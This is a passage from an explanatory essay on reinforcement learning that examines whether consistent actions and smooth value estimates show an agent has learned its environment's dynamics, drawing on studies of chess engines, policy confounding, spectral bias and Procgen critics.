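- Playing the move that Leela itself recommends. A tiny change is legitimate here because the game is one move closer to its end.

The table gives the share of positions in which the ratings differed by more than each amount. Leela examined 400 nodes of its search tree per position.

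| Check | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For rotations and reflections, Fluri and colleagues generated unusual positions and recorded the largest difference across seven transformations. The other positions came from a database of games. Still, Leela rated about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%) very differently depending on the board's orientation. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, then lowered the chance to 0% once Black had played it.

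Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm that evolved positions to make the ratings disagree. With 1,600 nodes per position, the share of positions with differences above 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5% over three runs. Random sampling therefore understated how often large failures occur in the positions a determined opponent might look for.

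A failed check proves an error, because two positions with the same true value can't both be rated correctly if their ratings differ. At least one rating must be wrong by half the difference or more, but the check doesn't show which. It also doesn't show that Leela lacks the dynamics, because its search follows the exact rules of chess. The mistake comes from the network's estimates and from a search too short to correct them.

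A passed check proves much less. A program that rates every position as 0 passes all four perfectly. A program that only counts the pieces on each side passes the rotation and swapping checks, even though it has no information about how the pieces move. Fluri and colleagues point out that failing to find an inconsistency doesn't mean there are none.

Consistency can still be some evidence of quality when nobody has trained for it directly. Hu, Cao and colleagues' *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) had six language models rate chess positions. The models' ranking by consistency across four transformations matched their ranking by accuracy, except in the top two places. Rotation was a separate case, and all six models failed it, giving at most 10.6% of the rotated pairs ratings within three pawns' value of each other.

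Search alone can also produce consistency. Hu and colleagues describe earlier experiments on Stockfish, another strong chess program, in which deeper search made the ratings much more consistent. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth. A program that searches deeply enough with the correct rules will rate equivalent positions alike even if its network hasn't learned that they are equivalent.

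### Symmetry that the designer supplies

A designer can build the same kind of consistency into a network, for example through its architecture. A chess position without pawns has eight orientations, counting rotations and reflections. If a program evaluates all eight and averages the results, the average can't depend on the orientation, even if the network's weights are random.

Another way is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of each training example with the same correct answer. This encourages the network to treat the copies alike but doesn't guarantee it. Hu and colleagues suggest both rotated training boards and symmetry-aware encodings to fix the failures they found.

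Neither remedy necessarily teaches the network what actions do. In Nim, the order of the heaps doesn't matter, so a designer could sort them by size before the network sees them. An agent like the one Zhou and Riis trained would then choose the same move for all 60 arrangements of heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. If that move was to take eight counters from the largest heap, it would be wrong all 60 times.

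Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on forecasting questions and prompted it to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between a forecast and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious disagreements between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An investigator who uses symmetric pairs as evidence about what an agent has learned should therefore choose a symmetry that the designers didn't supply.

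## What consistent actions show

The argument that consistent actions show learned dynamics has two premises: the agent acts similarly in similar states, and a memorised policy would not. Whether the first premise holds depends on how similarity is measured and which states the observer can compare.

In Suau's version of Key2Door, an agent that follows the best policy meets seven of the fourteen possible observations. It goes left at location 2 without the key and right in the other six. Location 2 is the only location it sees both with and without the key, and it chooses a different direction in each case. This is reasonable evidence that the agent uses the key bit, but an agent that uses the key bit at location 2 and walks right out of habit from location 3 onwards would behave in exactly the same way.

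The second premise is often false. A table that stores "right" for locations 3, 4, 5 and 6 when the agent has the key is a memorised policy, and it takes the same action in all four. Memorising leads to erratic behaviour only if training paired neighbouring states with unrelated actions, which good policies seldom require. Networks that memorise also tend to interpolate, as the maze agent with the "soft" lookup table does.

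### Other causes of consistent actions

Even if both premises hold for an agent, at least four causes other than learned dynamics can make it choose similar actions in similar states.

A policy that ignores a relevant variable treats states that differ only in that variable as the same. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing rested on it and vertically if another book lay on top. The robot learned from human demonstrations instead of rewards. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but the horizontal one appeared more often with a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible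 and rebalanced the data.

If every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random, a fixed list of actions produces the same behaviour every time. Suau and colleagues review earlier evidence that memorised action sequences can score highly in Atari games that have no random events, and that some agents have used an on-screen timer or passing background clouds to choose their actions. In their own example, an agent that observes both its location and the time must cross a grid while avoiding penalty cells. Once it always takes the same route, the time alone is enough to pick the right action, and the agent would then turn at step five wherever it was.

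An agent that interpolates between stored cases will usually act similarly in nearby states, because those states often share the same closest case. This kind of consistency comes from the similarity measure and does not depend on what the actions do.

**Habit.** A habit often involves ignoring a variable too, but the variable seems unnecessary only because of the agent's own behaviour.

### Consistency as evidence

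None of this makes consistency worthless as evidence. Bayes' rule, written with odds, shows how much it counts. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that the agent has learned the dynamics, $H$ the hypothesis that it has only a habit, and $E$ the evidence. Then:

$$\frac{\Pr(D \mid E)}{\Pr(H \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(D)}{\Pr(H)} \times \frac{\Pr(E \mid D)}{\Pr(E \mid H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not favour either hypothesis, however striking it looks.

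All the probabilities in the following example are invented. Suppose we start with even odds and consider only these two hypotheses. We expect consistent actions with probability 0.95 if the agent has learned the dynamics and 0.90 if it has a habit. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so after seeing consistent actions the probability of learned dynamics rises from 0.50 to:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

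Suppose we test the agent in a state where the habit gives the wrong action. An agent that has learned the dynamics passes with probability 0.9, and one with a habit passes with probability 0.1. A pass multiplies the odds that the agent has learned the dynamics by 9, which raises the probability to about 0.90. This assumes that, for each kind of agent, having acted consistently doesn't change its chance of passing the test.

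Watching the agent for longer doesn't provide as much evidence as the single test. About 41 observations of consistency would match the test if they were independent, but they aren't, because the same habit produces the same actions in every episode. After a few episodes, another thousand along the same path add almost no evidence.

Inconsistent actions can be more informative than consistent ones. In the same example, an agent that has learned the dynamics acts inconsistently with probability 0.05, compared with 0.10 for an agent with a habit. Inconsistent actions would therefore halve the odds that the agent has learned the dynamics, lowering the probability to about 0.33.

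A larger problem is that the example has only two hypotheses. A third is that the agent has a general reactive rule, such as "left without the key, right with it". This rule works in every state of the task, so we can assume that, like learned dynamics, it produces consistent actions with probability 0.95 and passes the test with probability 0.9. If each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third, the probability of learned dynamics after both results is only about 0.47, because the test makes a habit unlikely but can't distinguish learned dynamics from the reactive rule.

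If agents rarely formed habits, the starting odds would favour learned dynamics and this whole problem would matter less.

### How a policy creates false correlations

Suau and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning may produce habits even when nobody has put a misleading clue in the environment. They call the cause policy confounding, in which the agent's own policy creates a false correlation between its observations and rewards.

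Their explanation starts from state representations. A state consists of several variables, such as the agent's location and whether it has the key. A state representation $\Phi$ keeps some of these variables and drops the rest. It is a Markov representation if, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the dropped variables are of no further help in predicting the reward or the next value of the representation:

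$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid s,a) = \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s),a)$$

This is closely related to bisimulation because it groups states only if their consequences match. In Key2Door, the location alone is not a Markov representation because it doesn't determine the reward for moving right from location 6. The location and the key bit together are Markov, and they are also minimal, meaning that dropping either would break the conditions.

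An agent doesn't visit every state, so Suau and colleagues define a weaker condition for a particular policy $\pi$. A representation is $\pi$-Markov if the two equations hold for the states that $\pi$ visits and the actions it might take there. Under the best policy in Key2Door, the agent always has the key from location 3 onwards, so the location alone is enough for that part of the corridor. If the agent never moves and always receives the same reward under a policy, the representation needs no variables.

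Suau and colleagues also prove that a policy never needs more variables than another policy that tries at least the same actions in the states both visit. An agent may therefore need less information as it stops trying alternative actions. Training a network only on the agent's recent experience then does little to preserve the information it no longer needs.

To define confounding, they use the do-operator from the theory of causal inference. It distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. Take an agent at location 6 that moves right:

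- If we watch the best policy, the reward is always 1, because the agent has always collected the key by then.
- If we set the location to 6 ourselves, written $\text{do}(L = 6)$, we have to consider every state with that location, including those without the key. The reward can be 1 or 0.

A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action, observing the representation's variables gives different rewards or next values than setting them does. Confounding usually means that a hidden common cause of two things makes one look like the cause of the other. Here the policy is the common cause, because it sends the agent to the key and then to location 6. Being at location 6 is therefore correlated with having the key, even though neither the location nor the walk there provides it.

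The main theorem connects these definitions. If a representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation and is still $\pi$-Markov, then the policy must have confounded it. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is no confounding. Setting the variables then gives the same rewards and next values as watching the policy.
2. Setting the variables covers every state that shares those values, whether the policy visits it or not. The representation's predictions are therefore correct in all of those states.
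3. That makes it a Markov representation. But it has fewer variables than the minimal one, which by definition can't lose any and remain Markov.

The theorem is about which representations would be sufficient, and doesn't say that a network will learn the smaller one. That needs experiments.

### Habits in three small environments

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and with DQN (deep Q-network), an off-policy method that learns action values from a replay buffer. They used three small grid environments and averaged the results over ten runs.

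In the main example, the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, and it has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. Because the signal disappears, the agent receives its ten latest observations as a memory. It always observes its location. The reward is 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

A good agent soon learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal. To test whether agents rely on location in this way, the researchers added a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. An agent that still uses the signal would cross back to the correct goal, whereas one that relies on its location would walk to the wrong goal.

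The other two environments follow the same pattern. Key2Door is the earlier version, with the key bit hidden. In Diversion, the agent observes its column and row, and the best path stays in the top row. Diversion therefore tests whether a habit can form when the agent sees everything it needs at every step.

| Environment | What a settled agent can ignore | How the test takes the agent off its usual path | Did random actions prevent the habit? |
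|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The colour of the signal | Ice pushes it onto the other path | Yes |
| Key2Door | Whether it has fetched the key | It starts one cell before the last | No |
| Diversion | Which row it is in | A sign forces it into the bottom row | Yes |

PPO agents developed the habit in all three. At first, their scores rose in both the training and altered test environments. Once they settled on one path, their test scores fell while their training scores stayed high. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 experiences kept performing optimally in both environments long after finding the best policy.

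To check that ignored variables were the cause, Suau and colleagues changed the signal in the Frozen T-Maze agent's memory from green to purple, left everything else the same, and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, changing the signal had a strong effect at the top right of the maze, where the agent has to choose its goal. By 100,000 steps, this effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered mainly at the start. The agent had therefore used the signal in the right place and later stopped, even though it was improving at the task.

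The size of the replay buffer made a large difference. DQN agents gradually stopped exploring over the first 20,000 steps. With a buffer of only 10,000 experiences, new data soon replaced the varied early data, and performance in the altered Frozen T-Maze fell. Suau and colleagues found similar effects in the other two environments. This suggests that the narrow data caused the habit, since the task and the learning method were the same with both buffer sizes.

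In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN agents with the small buffer kept performing well in the test if they continued to choose a random action 10% of the time. PPO agents also avoided the decline when the environment replaced their action with a random one 20% of the time. The same measures helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

Suau's simulations in a later version of Key2Door suggest a reason. He varied how often the policy chose the best action and counted how often the agent had the key when it was at location 6. A completely random policy had it 83% of the time. With two available actions, replacing 20% of the agent's choices with random ones leaves it choosing the best action 90% of the time, and that policy had the key on about 99.9% of visits. So the noise gave the agent almost no experience of being near the door without the key. The corridor in the 2024 experiments had a different starting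 cell, so the exact figures don't apply there, but the same shortage of examples probably explains the result. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, a couple of random moves can put the agent on the other path.

The experiments show that ordinary training can produce consistent, successful agents that rely on a habit. They don't show how common this is, because Suau and colleagues designed the environments to expose the problem and left open how much it matters in realistic tasks. The training method also matters, since Suau later suggested that a common way of rescaling PPO's improvement signal caused its failures. DQN's good scores show that its policy still used the necessary variables, but not that it had learned the dynamics, because a general reactive rule would also use those variables.

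### Why habits can look more consistent

If a policy ignores a variable, it gives the same action probabilities in any two states that differ only in that variable. A policy that uses the variable will sometimes act differently in the two states, so it may score lower on a simple measure of consistency.

We can count this in the later version of Key2Door, where the agent sees the key bit. Take all pairs of observations that are next to each other, either because the location differs by one or because only the key bit differs. There are 19 such pairs. Compare three policies by the number of pairs in which they choose the same action:

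| Policy | Same location, different key bit (7 pairs) | Neighbouring locations, same key bit (12 pairs) | All 19 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left without the key, right with it | 0 | 12 | 12 (63%) |
| The same, but always right from location 3 onwards | 4 | 11 | 15 (79%) |
| Always right | 7 | 12 | 19 (100%) |

The policy that is correct throughout the task is the least consistent of the three. The one with the habit is more consistent, and the one that always walks right gets a perfect consistency score, although it goes straight to the door without the key and never earns the reward.

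For some pairs, then, consistency is evidence that the agent has not learned the dynamics. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent with the habit acts the same way at location 6 with and without the key 95% of the time, and one that has learned the dynamics does so 5% of the time. If we start with even odds and see the agent act the same way in both cases, the probability that it has learned the dynamics falls from 50% to 5%.

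An investigator could avoid the problem by counting only pairs that call for the same action, which in the corridor are the 12 pairs with the same key bit. The correct policy then scores higher than the one with the habit, but only by 12 to 11. The policy that always goes right also scores 12. To choose the pairs, the investigator has to know the task well enough to work out the right actions, and it is then simpler to check whether the agent takes them.

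### Repeating the same mistake

Consistency over time can be just as misleading. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes agents that see a whole maze from above and have to reach a goal. In an unfamiliar maze, an agent may walk into a wall. It stays where it was and receives the same observation again, so a policy without memory or randomness repeats the move until the episode ends.

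An agent that keeps repeating a move that causes a collision is perfectly consistent, but it isn't using the new evidence about the dynamics that each failure provides. If it updated its predictions after the first collision, it would try something else.

Ghosh traces the problem to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little rather than from chance in the environment. After training on a limited set of mazes, an agent has data that fit many dynamics models, which match on the training mazes but differ on new ones. The probability distribution $P(M \mid D)$ describes the remaining uncertainty, where $D$ now stands for the training data and $M$ for a possible environment.

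*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), by Ghosh and his co-authors, describes the agent's situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. In the epistemic POMDP, an environment $M$ is drawn from $P(M \mid D)$ at the start of each episode, where $D$ is the training data, and the agent isn't told which one. An agent generalises as well as possible, given its training data, exactly when it maximises its expected reward in this problem. The best policy will often need memory, and it may include actions taken mainly to find out which environment the agent is in. The paper contrasts this with supervised learning, where methods can generalise well without explicitly taking epistemic uncertainty into account.

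Ghosh's simplest example is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. If the guess is wrong, the agent is penalised and must guess again for the same picture. Standard training produces a policy that always gives the label it estimates to be most likely. This is ideal when that label is right, but otherwise the agent repeats the same wrong guess indefinitely.

This can lose many points. Suppose, as an invented example, that the training data make "T-shirt" 80% likely and "coat" 20% likely for a new picture, each wrong guess loses one point, and the game stops after 20 guesses.

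- Always guessing "T-shirt" costs nothing 80% of the time and 20 the rest of the time, for an average of 4.
- Tossing a coin before every guess costs about 1 on average.
- Guessing "T-shirt" first and switching to "coat" if that fails costs 0.2 on average.

The coin-tossing agent uses the picture only to narrow the possible labels to two, and it acts differently from one moment to the next, but it still does better than the consistent agent. The best strategy is also inconsistent, in that it gives two different answers to the same picture.

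Repeated mistakes are only limited evidence that an agent has not learned the dynamics. The agent may have learned a great deal about the training mazes but have no memory in which to record that a move has just failed. However, *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) reports a test on four games from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and concludes that memory and adaptation alone do not ensure good generalisation. Training also has to represent the agent's uncertainty about how new levels behave. A method called LEEP approximates this by resampling the training levels, and Ghosh reports that it generalised better than PPO in all four games.

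### When consistency is worth more

A defender of the original inference can reply that these agents had unusually narrow experience. In an agent trained on many different paths, a habit that works on only one of them would often have failed, and training would have corrected it. Consistent success would then be harder to explain unless the agent knew the task better.

Varied training makes consistent, successful behaviour stronger evidence that a policy has learned the dynamics, because a policy relying on habit is less likely to behave that way. Suppose the probability of such behaviour is 0.95 under learned dynamics, and varied training reduces its probability under habit from 0.90 to 0.50. With even starting odds, observing the behaviour then raises the probability of learned dynamics to about 0.66 instead of 0.51. Varied training should also make habits less common, which raises the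 starting odds of learned dynamics.

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) give an example of how varied experience breaks a false correlation. An agent has to reach the centre of a cross from the end of one of its arms. Each of the four training versions has its own background colour and starting arm. On the best paths, the colour perfectly predicts the right action, so an agent could learn "when the background is this colour, go right" and ignore its position. But the agent can move from the end of one arm to the next. If it trains on every state it can reach, it meets each colour in each position, and the colour stops predicting the action. The researchers then test it on an unseen white background.

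Explore-Go begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, so the agent has to solve the task from wherever it ends up. The method improved performance on unfamiliar versions of several tasks, with both on-policy and off-policy algorithms.

Simulated bodies provide similar evidence. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, found that agents trained to control a humanoid body usually kept its upper half in a fixed posture, which worked well but differed between agents. When SAC agents took over in the middle of other SAC agents' successful runs, they failed 38% of the time, while the original agents failed less than 1% of the time from the same states. Starting some training episodes from states in an agent's own older runs, before its behaviour had narrowed, reduced the failure rate by more than two-thirds in most settings.

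So consistent behaviour is stronger evidence that an agent has learned the dynamics if we know that it often met states in training where the shortcut gives the wrong action. Knowing only that the training included some noise isn't enough, as Key2Door shows.

The defender can also point out that learned dynamics would sometimes produce consistent actions. With the key, the right action is the same at locations 3 and 6, so an agent that switched direction between them would be making a mistake. Many control tasks consist largely of states like these. Acting consistently in them is a minimum requirement, and an agent that doesn't meet it has either not learned the dynamics or not used them.

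Neither point rules out a general reactive rule. Suppose we train an agent in Key2Door from every starting location, with and without the key. The agent can no longer tell from its location whether it has the key, so the habit disappears, but the rule "go left without the key and right with it" still works from every location.

Varied training may also make an agent's value estimates less accurate, even as its actions become more reliable in new states. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to a DQN agent's replay buffer in a task with four connected rooms, its performance in unfamiliar layouts improved slightly. But its action values became less accurate on average across the training layouts, because the extra data included situations whose outcomes the agent could not estimate reliably.

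## What smooth value estimates show

The second apparent sign of learned dynamics is that value estimates change gradually from one state to the next. But "smooth" can mean two things here, and estimates can be smooth in one sense but not the other.

### Across states and along a path

Estimates are smooth across states if observations that look alike get similar values. A Lipschitz bound makes this precise. It holds with constant $L$ if, for every pair of observations $x$ and $y$,

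$$|V(x) - V(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

where $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the distance between the observations. A small $L$ means that a small change in what the agent sees never changes the estimate much.

Estimates are smooth along a path if each one fits the next estimate the agent comes to. The temporal-difference error measures the misfit:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The value can still fall sharply without causing an error, as long as the agent collects a reward that accounts for the fall.

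Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, expect the two kinds of smoothness to agree in most settings, but give the exception of a video-game character walking through a door into a new level, where the frames before and after look nothing alike but are one step apart. Key2Door has the opposite case, since location 6 without the key and location 6 with it differ by a single bit, but an agent needs ten moves to get from one to the other.

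Small errors along a path don't even guarantee that the estimates change steadily. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, compare two sets of estimates for six successive states, with no rewards and no discounting: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. Every error has size 1 in both sets, although the first climbs steadily and the second alternates. Both sets are also wrong, because the true values are all equal when there are no rewards.

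### A recording has no errors

Take one episode in an environment without chance, and store the discounted total that followed each state. Call the total from step $t$ onwards $G_t$. By definition,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1}$$

If the table uses these totals as its value estimates, then the error $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1} - G_t$ is 0 at every step. For the best path in Key2Door, the seven entries are 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 1. They rise evenly, but the table records only one episode and has no entries for the other seven observations.

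When outcomes depend on chance, errors can be suspiciously small. In the slippery corridor, the correct value at location 6 with the key is 0.98. A successful step right gives an error of about +0.02 and a slip gives about −0.02, so a perfect critic's errors average zero, although the individual errors are not zero. A table that stored the totals from one slippery episode, step by step, would have no errors on that episode, so it would look better than the perfect critic if we judged both on that episode alone.

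### Smooth and wrong

A critic trained on many episodes can still give smooth value estimates for the wrong reason. Suppose the Key2Door agent picks the best action 90% of the time and its critic uses only the agent's location. The agent almost always has the key when it reaches location 6, so the critic's estimate there settles at about 0.99.

Without the key, the true value at location 6 is $0.9 \times 0.76 + 0.1 \times 0 \approx 0.68$. The agent goes left 90% of the time, and going left is worth about 0.76. The other 10% of the time, it walks through the door and gets nothing.

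Between locations 3 and 6, the critic's estimates change by about 0.025 per cell. An accurate critic's estimate would change by about 0.31 when the key bit changes, which is about twelve times as steep if we count one bit and one cell as equal distances. The critic that ignores the key is therefore smoother than the accurate one, just as a policy with a habit can be more consistent than the correct policy.

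### Why correct values can be jagged

The correct values can also change abruptly in environments with simple rules, as they do for the robot near a cliff edge in gusty wind. Lyle and colleagues show a similar jump in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A car with slightly too little speed to reach the top needs another swing, so its value is well below that of a car that just makes it.

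Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed a more extreme example in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a number between 0 and 1. The first action doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. The second action also doubles it, but adds a tiny amount before dropping the whole-number part. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the state is at least one half, and loses a small amount whenever it uses the second action.

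Doubling magnifies small differences, so two states a millionth apart can be on opposite sides of one half about twenty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at that point still keeps 82% of its value. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the reward depends on the first digit. The tiny addition flips a digit $H$ places along, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. To act well, the agent has to read digit $H+1$ of the current state and flip it if it is 0.

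The graph of each action's effect has at most three straight pieces. But the best policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, or 2,048 for a discount factor of 0.9, and the optimal value function is a fractal with no smooth stretch. Dong and colleagues proved that for a policy made of straight pieces to earn even 92% of the best possible reward, the number of pieces must grow exponentially with $H$.

They also generated 1,000 random environments with at most four pieces per action and looked ten steps ahead. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they chose transition functions that fluctuated more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the environments. In one of these, DQN failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes, whereas a planner that used a learned model of the dynamics earned the optimal reward. The accurate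 world model here is simple but the values are very jagged, so a smooth critic would be a sign of failure.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Dong and colleagues looked at several simulated robot tasks and found no task whose action values were too complex for a large enough network to represent. They also note that the dynamics can be more complicated than the action values, for example when much of the state changes in intricate ways that never affect the reward.

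### Networks produce smooth estimates anyway

Neural networks learn gradual trends sooner than rapid fluctuations, a tendency called spectral bias. To see why, split the target function into waves of different frequencies. In a simplified theory of very wide networks, the error in wave $i$ after training for time $t$ shrinks in proportion to

$$e^{-\eta\,\kappa_i\,t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa_i$ depends on the network. For ordinary networks, $\kappa_i$ falls quickly as the frequency rises, so a network that stops training early has learned mostly the slow waves.

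Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) tested this in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, using an environment adapted from Dong and colleagues' work. The state was again a number between 0 and 1, and each of the two actions had a random transition function with ten bends. A four-layer network, trained in the usual way on rewards plus its own value estimates, gave values that were much too smooth.

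They suspected that the network was struggling because it learned from its own estimates, so they trained it on the true optimal values. It still missed the fluctuations after 400 passes through the data. A network with three times as many layers did no better, but the original network fitted well after 2,000 passes. When they replaced its first layer with one that turns the state into sine waves of various frequencies, it fitted perfectly after 400 passes.

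All these networks could have learned the same values, but the smoothness of their estimates depended on how long they trained and how the first layer was designed. The smoothest estimates came from networks that had learned less of the target.

The same change to the first layer improved SAC on the harder tasks in a standard set of simulated control problems and made little difference on the easier ones. This suggests that excessive smoothness also occurs outside toy environments.

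### Interference between states

A critic might assign 0.96 and 0.98 to neighbouring states because it has learned a trend, or because it has stored two separate numbers that happen to be close. We can't tell which from the outputs alone, but we can train the critic a little on one state and check whether its estimate for the other also changes.

This effect of one update on other predictions is called interference. Bengio and colleagues measure it with gradients, which give the direction in which training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the errors on two examples, the interference between them is

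$$\rho_{1,2} = \nabla_\theta J_1^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta J_2$$

Interference is positive when an update for one example also helps the other, and negative when it hurts the other. In a lookup table, interference between different entries is zero.

In one experiment, agents classified pictures through a small movable window, so that reinforcement learning could be compared with ordinary image classification. An agent first saw an 8 × 8 patch, then could move the window to reveal more or guess the label, with a limit of 20 steps. Among agents trained with temporal-difference learning on enough pictures, those with less interference tended to do worse on new pictures relative to the ones they had trained on. Ordinary classifiers showed the opposite pattern.

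The evidence for the agents is weaker than it sounds. When Bengio and colleagues combined all sizes of training set, the correlation was too weak to establish a trend, and the number of training pictures explained almost all of the gap between old and new.

Their Atari results show the mechanism more clearly. When a network learned to copy a trained agent's values, an update for one moment in the game also improved the estimates for moments up to about ten steps away. With Q-learning, in which the network learns from its own estimates, the improvement was more than ten times smaller. In another test, updates for neighbouring moments became more alike when the targets used more steps of real reward before relying on an estimate.

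### What temporal-difference learning fits first

Lyle and colleagues explain why learning from one's own estimates might have this effect. They start with a table of values and a fixed policy, and split the error into patterns across the states. They choose the patterns so that replacing each state's number with the average over its possible next states only multiplies pattern $i$ by a number $\lambda_i$. A pattern with $\lambda_i = 1$ has the same value in every state, while one with $\lambda_i = -1$ changes sign at every step.

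The size of each pattern in the error then shrinks over training time $t$ as

$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\, e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}$$

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states, with a discount factor of 0.99. Under temporal-difference learning, the error in the difference between their values has $\lambda = -1$ and shrinks at a rate of 1.99. The error in their average has $\lambda = 1$ and shrinks at a rate of 0.01, about 200 times more slowly. It therefore corrects differences between neighbouring states long before it corrects the overall level of the values. If the table learns from complete observed returns instead, every pattern of error shrinks at the same rate.

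The same factor, $1-\gamma\lambda_i$, determines how much each pattern contributes to the temporal-difference error. If a critic's estimates are all 0.5 too high, its temporal-difference errors are only 0.005 in size on most steps. The full 0.5 appears only when an episode ends and a real outcome replaces the next estimate. Small temporal-difference errors along a path are therefore weak evidence that the values are accurate, even for the states the agent visits.

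Early in training, the targets a neural network has to fit consist mostly of differences between nearby states. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting these targets pushes the network towards treating states separately, and that it continues to do so later in training. They trained networks first on rapidly fluctuating functions and then on a value function. These networks learned the values at the training states but did badly at states between them.

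To measure the effect in full-sized agents, they sampled a set of transitions from the agent's experience. They ran a single training update on each one and recorded how the estimates for all the sampled states changed, which gives a table with one row per update. They then counted the independent patterns in the table, ignoring weak ones, and called the count the update rank. A lookup table has the highest possible rank because each update changes only the entry for its own state. A critic with a single adjustable number has a rank of 1.

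In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of DQN agents rose well above that of an untrained network within about five million frames, and their updates came to resemble those of a lookup table. Agents that received no rewards kept a low rank. In Procgen games, the researchers compared PPO with a method that uses separate networks for the policy and the critic. The separate critic had the highest rank early in training in every game, and often throughout. The policy networks started lowest, though some overtook the critic later.

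A low rank doesn't show that a network has learned anything about the game, however, because untrained networks also spread each update widely across states. Lyle and colleagues treat interference as necessary for generalisation, but that doesn't establish whether the updates that spread are correct.

Their distillation experiments, in which fresh networks copied a trained agent's final values or actions, make it even harder to infer knowledge of the dynamics from smoothness. In Atari, the copies changed their actions less than the originals did when the researchers added noise to the picture or blended two pictures. In Procgen, copied policies did clearly better than the originals on new levels in five games. The copies trained only on the original agent's outputs, never on rewards or next states, so they became steadier, and sometimes better, without any extra information about what actions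 do.

### Critics that memorise levels

The most direct evidence against the inference comes from *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021). The paper examines Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps to a goal for a reward of 10. Two levels began with essentially the same scene, except that the background was black in one and blue in the other. A PPO agent finished the black level in 24 steps and the blue level in 50.

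The right opening move is the same in both levels, but the second has a lower value because its reward is further away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values would be about 7.9 and 6.1. The opening scene doesn't show how long a level is, yet the critic of an agent trained on 200 levels gave the shorter level the higher value, so it must have used features specific to each level, such as the background.

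Over a whole episode, this critic's estimate rose almost in a straight line, as the true value does when the agent approaches a single distant reward. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that the critic had memorised how many steps remained, though an observer who saw that line would probably think it had learned how each move brings the goal closer. An agent they trained on 10,000 levels played new levels better, but its estimates did not follow that line.

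That loss of accuracy is reasonable, because an agent that sees only part of a new level can't know how far away the goal is, however well it has learned the dynamics. Its best estimate is an average over the levels that might follow.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on training sets of six sizes, from 200 to 10,000 levels. In the games they highlight, the agents with less accurate values at the end of training scored better on new levels. Extra levels improve generalisation and make the values harder to fit, so this result doesn't show that accurate values cause poor generalisation.

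Their method uses separate networks for the policy and the critic, and also trains the policy network to predict advantages. Averaged over the 16 Procgen games, it scored 62% higher than PPO on new levels. Its critic, trained on 200 levels, still followed the straight line in Ninja. A policy can evidently generalise even when its critic memorises, so evidence about one may be of little use in judging the other.

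### When smoothness does count

Smooth value estimates are better evidence of learning when the network couldn't easily produce them without it. An investigator can check this by training the same network for the same time on random rewards, or by measuring how smooth its estimates are before training. If those estimates are just as smooth, smoothness doesn't distinguish a critic that has learned the task from one that hasn't.

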